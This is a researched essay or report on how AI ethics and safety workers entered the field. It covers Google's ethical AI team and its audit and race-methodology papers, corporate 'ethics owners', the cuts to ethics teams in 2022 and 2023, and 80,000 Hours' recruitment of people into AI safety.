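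In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) investigated where racial labels in data come from. Their main example was COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. Its developer disputed the analysis, and the argument became the most famous in the field. When Hanna and her co-authors contacted one of the ProPublica journalists, he did not know how the Florida county that supplied the records had decided each defendant's race. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin and had been Hanna's adviser in graduate school, told them that a person's recorded race can change between records even within a single jurisdiction.

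Their solution also came from sociology. Race can mean the group a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, what other people take them to be, or what they think other people take them to be. Researchers can also measure physical features such as skin colour. Researchers studying racial profiling need to know how people look to the police, while those studying voting need to know how people see themselves. In 1960, the American census stopped relying on interviewers' judgement and began asking people to identify their own race.

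Hanna and her co-authors also rejected the assumption that racial groups are interchangeable. A rule such as demographic parity treats every group alike and leaves out the history that made their positions unequal. They wanted researchers to study racism as well as race, and to start from the injustices that affected people describe. Sometimes this approach makes a statistical comparison unnecessary. A survey led by Rashida Richardson, the lawyer at AI Now, found that in nine of 13 jurisdictions, predictive policing systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

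Other parts of the paper fit the other authors' backgrounds. Its advice on photographs, where a labeller sees only a person's appearance, is close to Denton's work on images. Its discussion of legally protected groups and of communities' own knowledge suits Smith-Loud, who had spent years in civil-rights advocacy. These links are guesses, because the paper credits Hanna and Denton equally and does not identify who wrote each part. The link to Hanna is firmer, since her adviser supplied some of the evidence.

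An engineer might fairly complain that the paper is hard to use, because it recommends collecting several measures of race but acknowledges that researchers mostly have to work with census categories or something similar. Hanna knew this kind of objection. In an interview with UW-Madison's Graduate School, which Hunter College reposted, she said that people at Google solve a lot of problems by writing code or collecting data, and that part of her job was to push for broader answers.

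### The paper on internal audits

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) offered Google's engineers a framework for checking an AI system against the company's own ethical principles before release. Auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might affect, interview the people building it, and collect documents such as datasheets and model cards. They then test the system and agree with the engineers on what to change, or they may recommend dropping the project.

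"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" applies its auditing procedure to two imaginary products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Auditors would find that it might fail autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, and the developers could retrain it on more varied faces. The second product screens reports of child abuse. Because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, the company might well cancel it.

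Much of the method came from aerospace and medical devices, where Smart, joint first author with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, had worked on safety. The authors borrowed failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace, where engineers use it to list the ways a design could fail and set out to prevent them. They also borrowed the design history file from medical device manufacturers, who use it to record decisions, tests and risks throughout development. This is the clearest case of the team's research drawing on a recruit's earlier career. Smith-Loud specialised in assessing effects on society and human rights, according to Google Research's *Jamila Smith-Loud*, and the audit includes a social impact assessment. Mitchell and Gebru were among the other authors.

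Raji wrote the paper as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an organisation to which Google belonged, rather than as a Google hire. In 2017 she was a programmer at the start-up Clarifai, where she helped build a filter for nudity and violence that was more likely to flag pictures of people of colour. She was losing faith in a career in AI when Gebru spotted her in the lobby at NIPS and invited her to the Black in AI workshop, which she changed her flight to attend. She went on to co-write both the model cards paper and the audit paper, so the team could draw on Black in AI for collaborators as well as staff.

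Raji and colleagues argued that auditors inside a company can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders cannot. They conceded that such auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warned that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation.

### Changing products from the inside

The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change Google's products. Sometimes the team did this through quiet conversations. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member of the team talked to an engineer working on the feature, and after more discussions Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions.

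The team also helped persuade Google to limit its sales of face recognition, giving up possible revenue. Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any purpose, including police work. Google launched a service that recognised only public figures and offered it only to media companies it had vetted.

Mitchell asked colleagues to call some of Google's software "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition". She thought "facial analysis" was more accurate, and governments might soon regulate facial recognition, which is a way of identifying people. Her colleagues resisted until she brought in people two levels above her to repeat what she had said. At other times she wrote the code for a safeguard herself, because product teams did not regularly have engineers to spare for such work. Someone without her technical training could have given the same advice but could not have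 written the code.

*AI Theory Meets Business Practice* (Trierweiler, 2020), an August 2020 interview with Hanna, paraphrases her answers about working inside Google. She said the job gave her access to product teams, policies and internal processes, but that it was hard to know where a few researchers should intervene among the company's hundreds of products.

The team's access could be limited, as it was when the team tried to study Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a public Waymo dataset to examine whether pedestrian detection varied with skin tone. She was also interested in people who used wheelchairs or canes. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's employees wanted to know why the team was interested in skin colour and what it would do with the results, and the meetings went on for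 months before the work could proceed.

Waymo told Bloomberg that it used a range of sensors and methods to reduce the risk of bias, and that it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". That was reasonable, since a badly designed study could alarm the public needlessly. But Waymo also kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish. The dataset was already public, so in this case working for Google made it harder for the researchers to study it.

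Gebru sometimes tried to influence Google from outside. She told Bloomberg that when the team could not change things internally, it would publish a paper and hope that the attention it attracted would lead to change inside the company. A conference such as FAT* was useful for this as well as for recruitment, because managers found it harder to dismiss a paper that outside reviewers had accepted. Google replied to Bloomberg in general terms, saying that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and more than 200 publications in the past year.

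Mitchell and Smith-Loud both expected to be able to serve Google as well as the groups they worried about. Mitchell said the team was helping Google make good decisions about things that could harm people who were already marginalised, not criticising its products, and that she had wanted to stay for years. Smith-Loud, in her interview with Reeve, spoke of advocating both for users and for communities that had suffered systematic exclusion.

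In 2020 Dean helped Gebru win another promotion. His only suggestion was that she work with the people developing large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of writing, to keep the models consistent with Google's AI principles. Gebru took the advice, and language models became the subject of the paper over which she left the company.

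## Ethics managers in product companies

Mitchell and Gebru led researchers, but much of the ethics work in technology companies fell to managers who advised product teams and drafted rules for them. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called these employees "ethics owners", because companies say that whoever is responsible for a project "owns" it. Owners rarely do all the work and have to get other departments to cooperate. Most of the ethics owners in the study had strong backgrounds in computer science, which fits poorly with the idea that social scientists got the ethics jobs and engineers got the safety jobs.

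### Seventeen interviews

Metcalf and his co-authors interviewed 17 people and did fieldwork, which included sitting in on meetings of ethics owners. All 17 worked or had worked at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics. The other two supervised nobody but had spoken out about ethics in the industry.

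A few of the 17 had MBAs or social science degrees, possibly on top of technical training, and one had a background in the humanities. The article describes in detail one woman who worked for a company that sold software to other businesses. She had spent decades in engineering and management, yet she was fluent in the language of justice and fairness. She gave talks, reviewed products and wrote academic conference papers. Engineers tried to provoke her on Twitter.

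Metcalf and Moss described a more even mix of backgrounds when they presented the work the following year. According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), some interviewees were engineers and others came from social science, law and the humanities. Their titles ranged from "responsible AI lead" to head of a legal or policy team.

The study can't be used to estimate what share of all ethics owners were engineers, because the researchers looked for people who already had the responsibility or had made ethics a personal mission, and a sample of 17 is small. It is also little evidence of what companies wanted when they filled these posts, since someone who had spent twenty years as an engineer before taking on ethics had probably been hired for their programming. But the interviews do show that a computing background didn't rule someone out of the job, and that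 a large company could put someone in charge of ethics without recruiting a social scientist.

### What the job involved

Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Journalists and academics had exposed scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data in the 2016 American election and racial bias in face recognition. An ethics owner had to bring such criticism into the company and turn it into something employees could act on. The woman at the business software company, for example, had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting customers.

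It was unclear where an ethics owner belonged in the company. Ethics overlapped with the work of several departments, including legal, policy, safety, research and product design. Some companies had to decide whether the ethics owner should report to an executive who dealt mainly with the company's own technology or to one who dealt mainly with the outside world, such as the chief executive or the top lawyer. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners tended to look for things the company could do but was not yet doing. This made the job easier to place, but it also meant that the existing departments largely determined what the job was.

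No one knew how to tell whether an ethics owner was doing well. Colleagues in charge of security or legal affairs had established practices to follow, and other employees' annual reviews depended heavily on data such as revenue or clicks. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics owners discussed how to include some measure of ethics in those reviews. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. Such savings are hard to prove because they come from avoiding scandals.

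In a follow-up report, *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) described a further difficulty: companies collect information about their users, but their products also affect people who never use them. For example, an ethics owner could learn little from a bank's customer data about people the bank had discouraged from applying.

### Three beliefs that could absorb the work

Metcalf and colleagues thought companies might absorb ethics into their usual way of doing business, and traced this danger to three beliefs common in the technology industry.

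Meritocracy is the belief that successful people owe their success to ability and can apply that ability to almost anything. Ethics owners themselves talked about the need to "hire the best people" from "top schools". Some companies treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which left them free to dismiss it, although they were less likely to know how a police force or a landlord would use the software than what it could do.

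Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A senior management consultant told the researchers that an AI system would cause no trouble if its makers had chosen the data well, checked it for fairness and reduced any bias. Moss responded in his Stanford talk that many of the most stubborn social problems come from products that work exactly as intended.

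Market fundamentalism is the belief that a free market will recognise and reward the best products. People who hold it tend to support only the ethical measures that do not reduce profits. One executive worried that "if we play by these rules that kind of don't even exist", the company would be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

The executive may have been right. A company that turns down business for ethical reasons can lose it to a less scrupulous rival, whatever its managers believe about markets. Google gave up possible revenue when it limited its sales of face recognition, but it could easily afford to. Some of the interviewees sensibly concluded that governments should regulate the whole industry.

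A later study gives some reason to doubt that the ethics owners' training also explains why they accepted so much of the industry's thinking. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of the researchers, Andrew Smart, had helped write Google's audit framework. The interviewees ran into much the same obstacles, though their expertise ranged from software engineering to the humanities.

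Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. A former engineer said that no vice-president would hold up a launch over an ethical problem, and an employee with a background in philosophy complained that teams asked for an ethics review too late. A director at another large company told Ali that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

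Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on tact. One doctoral student who had worked at several companies seldom said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Margaret Mitchell had done something similar when she gave model cards a neutral name. But this goodwill depended on personal relationships, which companies disrupted by repeatedly reorganising their teams. An intern told Ali that his team had three bosses in three months.

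These accounts may be too mild. Ali and her co-authors contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst stories may have had the most reason to stay silent, although people with no complaints may also have ignored the request.

### How three people got their posts

Kathy Baxter created her own job. She had worked in technology since 1998, including a decade at Google, before joining the business software company Salesforce in 2015. Her field was user research, the study of how people use products, and she had a master's degree in engineering psychology, according to Stanford Law School's *Kathy Baxter*.

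Salesforce employees set out plans under standard headings that include values, metrics and obstacles. Baxter used these headings to describe an AI ethics job and sent the description to the chief scientist, Richard Socher, who forwarded it to the chief executive, Marc Benioff. Six days later she was on Socher's team, according to Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019). Socher, who had already been asking for her views on ethics in his conversations with Benioff, gave her a route to the chief executive that an outsider would have lacked.

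Baxter advised on warnings in Salesforce's analytics software. If a customer built a model that used American zip codes, the software could warn that a zip code often stands in for race and ask whether the customer wanted to include it. Salesforce couldn't see its customers' data or models, so it couldn't check what they did next. Baxter wrote in January 2019 that people in her position met apathy more than hostility. Colleagues would nod at a proposal, and then she would hear nothing more.

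Salesforce hired Paula Goldman from outside as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, starting on 7 January 2019. Goldman had run a technology and society programme at Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, and had a Harvard doctorate on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. She already sat on the advisory council for the office she would lead, so Salesforce could assess her work before hiring her. According to Salesforce, Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer and her future boss, said working with her on the council had impressed him.

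Paula Goldman's appointment at Salesforce also came amid the kind of outside pressure the ethics owners described. Critics had attacked the company for selling software to US Customs and Border Protection, and MediaPost expected the contract to come up in her new job (*Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*).

Rumman Chowdhury joined the consulting firm Accenture in January 2017 to lead its work on responsible AI. The post was new, and she said in *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture* that nobody knew what it would entail. Accenture wanted someone who understood both the technology and how people and institutions react to it. Chowdhury was a working data scientist with a doctorate in political science, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rumman Chowdhury*.

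Accenture also expected Chowdhury to build a business. She helped develop a tool that could equalise a model's false positive rates across groups, such as the rates at which men and women would wrongly get a loan, and show the client the trade-offs. She preferred the word "responsible" to "ethical" because she didn't think it was her place to tell people what morality is. She asked clients for their company's stated values and worked from those, so she was answerable more to the client's principles than to any outside group.

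Baxter, Goldman and Chowdhury had backgrounds in psychology, social investment and political science, so they fit the popular picture of an ethics hire better than most of the 17 interviewees did. This may be partly because companies wanted public representatives who were good at explaining social questions. Baxter's duties included public relations, and Chowdhury spent her first year mostly raising awareness. A journalist looking for an ethics manager to profile would find people like them before an engineer who reviewed products out of public view.

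### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Several companies cut their ethics staff within a few months of each other. In September 2022, Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in the company's products. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that a vice-president had been promoting the team only a year earlier.

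By then Chowdhury had left Accenture, founded an auditing company called Parity, and moved to Twitter as an engineering director on its machine learning ethics team. Elon Musk bought Twitter that autumn, and in November the company laid off Chowdhury and other members of the team, according to Gizmodo. She later said people wrongly saw such teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing scientific work, the Berkman Klein Center (2023) reported.

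Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose closure is the best documented, helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. In 2020 it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recording that Platformer obtained and reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He refused to reconsider the reorganisation but said the team would survive, and Microsoft eliminated it on 6 March 2023.

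Montgomery defended the reorganisation by arguing that ethics staff would do more good inside the product teams. This was reasonable, since Microsoft transferred most of the team to other parts of the company, and many of Ali's interviewees had wanted to be involved earlier in a product's development. The remaining employees said they were too few to carry out their plans. They had also warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking prompts that used those artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking these prompts, though the company said it had made other changes in response.

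Amazon and Google also reduced their responsible AI teams, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the *Financial Times*. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of ethics staff laid off in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs at large technology companies. Ethics teams were so small that losing a few dozen people could close several of them. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote company-wide rules, and said it had more people working on responsible AI than six years earlier.

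### Ethics posts in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many companies were managing the risks of AI under the name "AI governance". In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, a survey by IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, 77% of organisations said they were working on it. The survey lists ethics alongside privacy, legal affairs, security and several other functions. IAPP produced the research with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so both had an interest in showing that the field was growing.

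In 2019 ethics owners had few outside rules to follow, and one of them said that the lack of regulation made the job logistically easier. By 2025, IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* listed new laws, regulations and standards among the main reasons organisations were setting up governance programmes. These programmes need people who can interpret a law and document compliance, which makes lawyers and privacy specialists stronger candidates for the jobs.

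Goldman kept her post through the cuts. By February 2026 she was also an executive vice-president of product, according to Salesforce. In September she published a guide to using AI at work, according to her website, *Paula Goldman*. The dispute over Salesforce's government customers also continued. In 2026 some 1,400 employees signed a letter about the possible use of the company's AI agents by the immigration agency ICE, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. They argued that this use could violate Salesforce's own policies on the ethical and humane use of technology.

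## How 80,000 Hours and its community sent people to safety teams

In the late 2010s, people who wanted to work on AI safety could ask a charity, 80,000 Hours, for help. By contrast, Kathy Baxter had to invent her own ethics job at Salesforce, and nobody knew what Rumman Chowdhury's post at Accenture would entail when she joined. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical career, was part of the effective altruism movement and tried to get talented graduates working on the problems it considered most pressing. In 2017 its largest focus was technical AI safety.

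### From an article to an introduction

Most people started with the website. About 3,000 people a month looked at its profile of AI as a global problem, which ended with the line "Want to work in AI safety? We can help." According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), that appeal brought in one or two great candidates a month.

For readers who wanted to go further, 80,000 Hours published an AI safety reading list in August 2016 and a review of machine learning PhDs in June 2017. The review covered how to get into a PhD program and how to test whether it would suit you. The 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Dario Amodei of OpenAI in 2017, Jan Leike of DeepMind in March 2018, and Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler in November 2018. Students who knew nobody at a laboratory could now hear its staff explain how to get hired. 80,000 Hours reported that the podcast grew from 4,000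 to 15,000 subscribers during 2018 and that the average listener got through more than half of each episode, although many episodes lasted two or three hours.

80,000 Hours found that its most promising readers almost always needed some personal contact, as well as reading, before they changed careers. In February 2017 it stopped giving workshops and moved its advisers to one-to-one calls, partly because, by its own scoring, an hour spent advising well-chosen applicants achieved more than an hour spent on workshops. Successful applicants wrote out their plans and questions, then talked to an adviser on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes. They first narrowed down the options, then discussed practical steps. The adviser might suggest a particular job or a source of funding for retraining, and would introduce the applicant to specialists. One of these specialists was David Krueger, a doctoral student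 in Montreal and an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute.

In September 2017 the 80,000 Hours website had 162,640 visitors, of whom 3,042 spent at least five minutes on a career review or a problem profile. Only 225 people applied for advice, and 41 received it. The organization expected about eight of the 41 to make a major career change within 18 months.

80,000 Hours' advisers wanted roughly the top fifth of applicants. In 2018 a typical strong applicant had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read the material on AI safety and wanted help getting into a graduate programme. Before a laboratory saw such a person, 80,000 Hours had already checked for academic ability and concern about the problem, which safety teams also looked for. It mainly advised people already somewhat involved in effective altruism. In 2017, 48% of its 274 strongest applicants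 came through appeals on the website, and another 23% came through the movement's EA Global conferences.

80,000 Hours also tried filling jobs directly. One adviser spent three weeks in 2017 looking for candidates for specific posts, which led to two hires and seven trials. The charity started a job board too. At first it knew of no one who had clearly changed jobs because of the board, but by the end of 2018 it had recorded several placements, including at DeepMind.

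### Where the recruits went

More than half of those who switched to technical AI safety in 2017 were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject at university, and had come across effective altruism without being active in it. They found that 80,000 Hours offered more concrete next steps than anyone else.

Most of them went on to further study. 80,000 Hours counted more than 15 people in graduate school preparing for technical safety research, one of whom had published a paper on the subject. Because a doctorate takes years, few of these students could have joined a company as research scientists before 2020. Any help the charity gave safety teams in the late 2010s must therefore have come mainly through people who could start sooner.

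The two best-documented people whom 80,000 Hours helped move towards an AI company both came from law and were heading for policy jobs. Michael Page had been practising law to give away part of his salary. He left after reading an 80,000 Hours article, worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then became a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his career change forward by two years. Cullen, a Harvard law student, was considering corporate, environmental or prison law until an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and a job offer at the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2018, Cullen was planning to join OpenAI.

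In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it hoped its headhunters would eventually become "a major source of candidates" for the safety and policy teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. This was part of a plan for expansion, so they presumably weren't one yet, but the teams were so small that even one successful introduction could matter.

### How 80,000 Hours counted its results

80,000 Hours measured its work in "plan changes". It recorded one whenever somebody reported that the charity had led them to switch to a path they expected to do more good. Staff then scored each change by how much extra good they expected it to do. Taking a pledge to give to charity might score 1, and entering one of 80,000 Hours' priority careers would usually score 10.

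The number of career plan changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. Technical AI safety was among the main destinations, along with other AI jobs, effective altruist nonprofits, work on biological risks, and high-paying jobs that people took in order to donate. Another 38 changes in 2018 brought the cumulative total to 133, although staff later downgraded nine of them.

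During 2017 staff decided that their best results were worth far more than 10 points, and they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. 80,000 Hours reported that its annual total on this new scale had doubled, from roughly 1,200 points to 2,400. It also reported ten changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000. Adding these to the lower-rated changes gives about 3,200 points, which is more than the reported total because some of those points didn't belong to 2017. The ten changes rated 100 covered the charity's whole history, and only three were from that year. The change rated 1,000 had already scored 100 the year before, so it added only 900.

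| Rating | Changes recorded in 2017 | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 728 | 73 |
| 1 | 632 | 632 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| Total | 1,414 | 2,405 |

The arithmetic is correct, but one person's career change accounts for more than a third of the year's points. Staff valued that change at $20 million in donations and thought the true figure could be anywhere from $700,000 to $60 million.

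The charity could rate a change 10 before the person had a job. It estimated that about 30% of the people behind these larger changes had not yet reached any milestone, and most of those had applied to a graduate programme but not yet received an offer. Another 30% were still building skills or credentials. Only 40% had begun work that the charity thought was doing good.

### What it later said it had got wrong

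The most serious correction came in 2019, when Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the highest-rated career changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that the 2018 review had overstated the charity's effect by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says that staff had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to change someone's career, and that five changes once rated 100 or more did not meet their new standard.

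They thought they had been most mistaken about people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement might have helped those people make the same change. Cotra's finding therefore casts more doubt on the importance of 80,000 Hours than on that of the community. If a recruit would have heard about OpenAI from a friend at EA Global anyway, the adviser made little difference, but the recruit still came through the same network.

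The charity also admitted that it had given diversity too little priority. Its full-time core team was three white men in 2014 and seven white men at the end of 2017, although about half of its freelancers were women. It said the wider community also skewed heavily towards white men, and warned that such an imbalance can reinforce itself. This risk is especially high for a service that works by introducing people to one another.

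80,000 Hours made another mistake that may have sent more people towards AI than it intended. Between about 2017 and 2019, it gave its most enthusiastic readers the impression that it cared about little besides AI. When a staff member polled some of them in early 2020, they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff did.

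80,000 Hours staff were unsure whom to encourage to go into AI safety. In early 2018, some leading safety researchers told them that a candidate should be able to get into one of the world's top three machine learning PhD programmes. 80,000 Hours set the bar at the top ten, though with some doubt. It had advised people in 2017 under older recommendations, and it was not confident enough in the new ones to tell them to change course. It was somewhat reassured that a machine learning degree would also qualify them for engineering or AI policy.

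### Summer programmes, fellowships and forums

People could enter the field without 80,000 Hours. In 2015 MIRI, the institute in Berkeley, began running summer programmes for people strong in mathematics who might do its kind of research. AI Safety Camp, which first met in 2018, put volunteers into small teams to work on a research question. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the studies of doctoral students in machine learning through its AI fellowship, choosing its first seven fellows in 2018 and eight more in 2019.

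The Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work, grew out of LessWrong in 2018. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people working on alignment must earn "significant trust" from existing members before the moderators admit them, and can do so by posting good work on LessWrong. The forums gave unknown researchers a way to become known, much as FAT* did in fairness research, although newcomers to the Alignment Forum had to build a reputation with its members instead of relying on anonymous review.

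The best figures on how much each route mattered come from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. The survey, described in Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, asked 329 people to name the four main influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. A quarter named a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours, 12% the EA Global conferences or their regional versions, and 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

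These percentages probably exaggerate the movement's share of recruitment to company safety teams. The funder chose whom to survey, partly to evaluate its own grants, and included people in policy and promising newcomers as well as laboratory staff. It might have missed an engineer who joined a safety team by applying through a company's website. The survey does suggest that student groups, which hardly appear in 80,000 Hours' own records, were at least as important as the organization's advisers.

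### A study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined these activities together in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed had worked on the ethics side of the field, at the AI Now Institute and Upturn, according to Princeton CITP. The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who had earlier interviewed ethics owners.

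Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began their research in 2022. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, she said they started with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and also looked early on at 80,000 Hours. They analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists and other people worried about threats to human survival had merged into a single community, and that its recruitment and research sustained each other.

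They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. As a result, she decides to make a career of reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. If she later posts her own research there, other students can read it.

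According to early 80,000 Hours records, its advisers gave people AI safety research to read and introduced them to researchers in the field. Within about a year, one of those people had published a safety paper. Open Philanthropy provided half the money 80,000 Hours raised in its 2017 funding round, and also made its grant to OpenAI that year.

Ahmed and her colleagues described the community's culture but did not count how many safety researchers had come through it. Their account also cannot show whether recruits took their views from the community or joined because they already held them. Timing matters too, because the community funded by the FTX Future Fund, which opened and collapsed in 2022, was much richer than the one that recruited for DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017.

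Ahmed described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest, and did not think recruits were cynical. She said that not all of her interviewees considered themselves effective altruists. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss their worries about AI and be taken seriously.

### Was the community too closed?

A community that advises, trains, funds and hires its own members may fail to notice its mistakes. Transformer makes this argument at length, although its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the field. Many safety researchers work, live and socialise together in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. People judging a research idea may be slow to call it bad when they are also the author's friends and possible employers.

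Hiring can work the same way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a small team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier, because he would have to vet a stranger. That makes sense for a small team with little time, but if every team does the same, a capable stranger never gets a first job in the field.

David Krueger mentored 80,000 Hours' advisees while he was a student. Later, as a professor, he criticised the AI safety field's habits. He asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine learning conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy.

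Some evidence suggests that outsiders seldom check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. This was a pilot in which one person did all the coding, and it had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, where replications may be just as rare.

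Defenders of the community can reply that it had little choice. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A student who wanted to work on alignment in 2015 would have struggled to find a supervisor, so people who thought the problem was urgent had to write reading lists and find mentors themselves. They also wanted to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

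This is a good reply for the late 2010s. The route was also less closed than the objection implies, because 80,000 Hours was sending its technical recruits to do PhDs in machine learning, where they had to satisfy examiners who might have no interest in effective altruism.

The reply is much weaker now, because a field that can easily attract outsiders has less reason to rely on people its members already know. Ahmed pointed out that 80,000 Hours had originally recommended AI safety partly because it was neglected, and that this was no longer true with so much money going into it. Saphra called safety "super, super hot" among students.

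### The route in 2025 and 2026

Much of the training has moved out of universities and into short programmes. Full-time students at Stanford started the best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career people with experienced safety researchers. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

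Hobbhahn took parts of both the old route and the new one. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate to prepare for safety work, much as 80,000 Hours was advising. In 2022 he got a grant to do safety research on the side. He then paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo.

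Others have reached companies through student groups. Asya describes how Gabe was given a book on threats to humanity's survival when he arrived at Harvard, and joined a few students discussing the subject in a dining hall. He went on to a long workshop, a research boot camp and an internship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He also ran Harvard's AI safety group, and eventually several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. Asya's team, which funds many such programmes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

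80,000 Hours still gives one-on-one advice, and it now also publishes guidance on whether to work at a leading AI company. One of its advisers, Kasewa, has spoken to about 1,400 people, while the whole charity advised 217 in 2018.

Some insiders think the system produces too narrow a range of people. *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes this to the academics and technical staff who started the movement, and criticises 80,000 Hours for giving far more attention to researchers than to people who build organisations. guneyulasturker credits effective altruists with creating the field and doing a pretty good job overall, but repeats the criticism that the field's training became "over-optimized for researchers".

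Experienced people from other professions have found it especially hard to move into AI safety. One set of interviews covered 18 professionals who were trying to do so, from fields such as law, government, healthcare and operations. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the 18 had come to feel they could not keep trying. Most of the group had come forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems in the field, so people with bad experiences were probably over-represented.

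Seven organisation leaders and recruiters in the same interviews said employers had difficulties too. One post attracted 670 applications. Some applicants had used AI to produce CVs that matched the job perfectly, but could not discuss the experience they had listed. At another organisation, people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly when given real work.

But several people on the hiring side described testing candidates' values with questions that favoured those who had attended certain events and programmes and learned the community's vocabulary. Safety teams had a reason to ask about motivation in 2018, when Leike found little enthusiasm for AI safety. But a lawyer with 20 years' experience may fail such a test because she has never been to EA Global, even if she cares just as much about the risks of AI.

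## How OpenAI staffed its safety team

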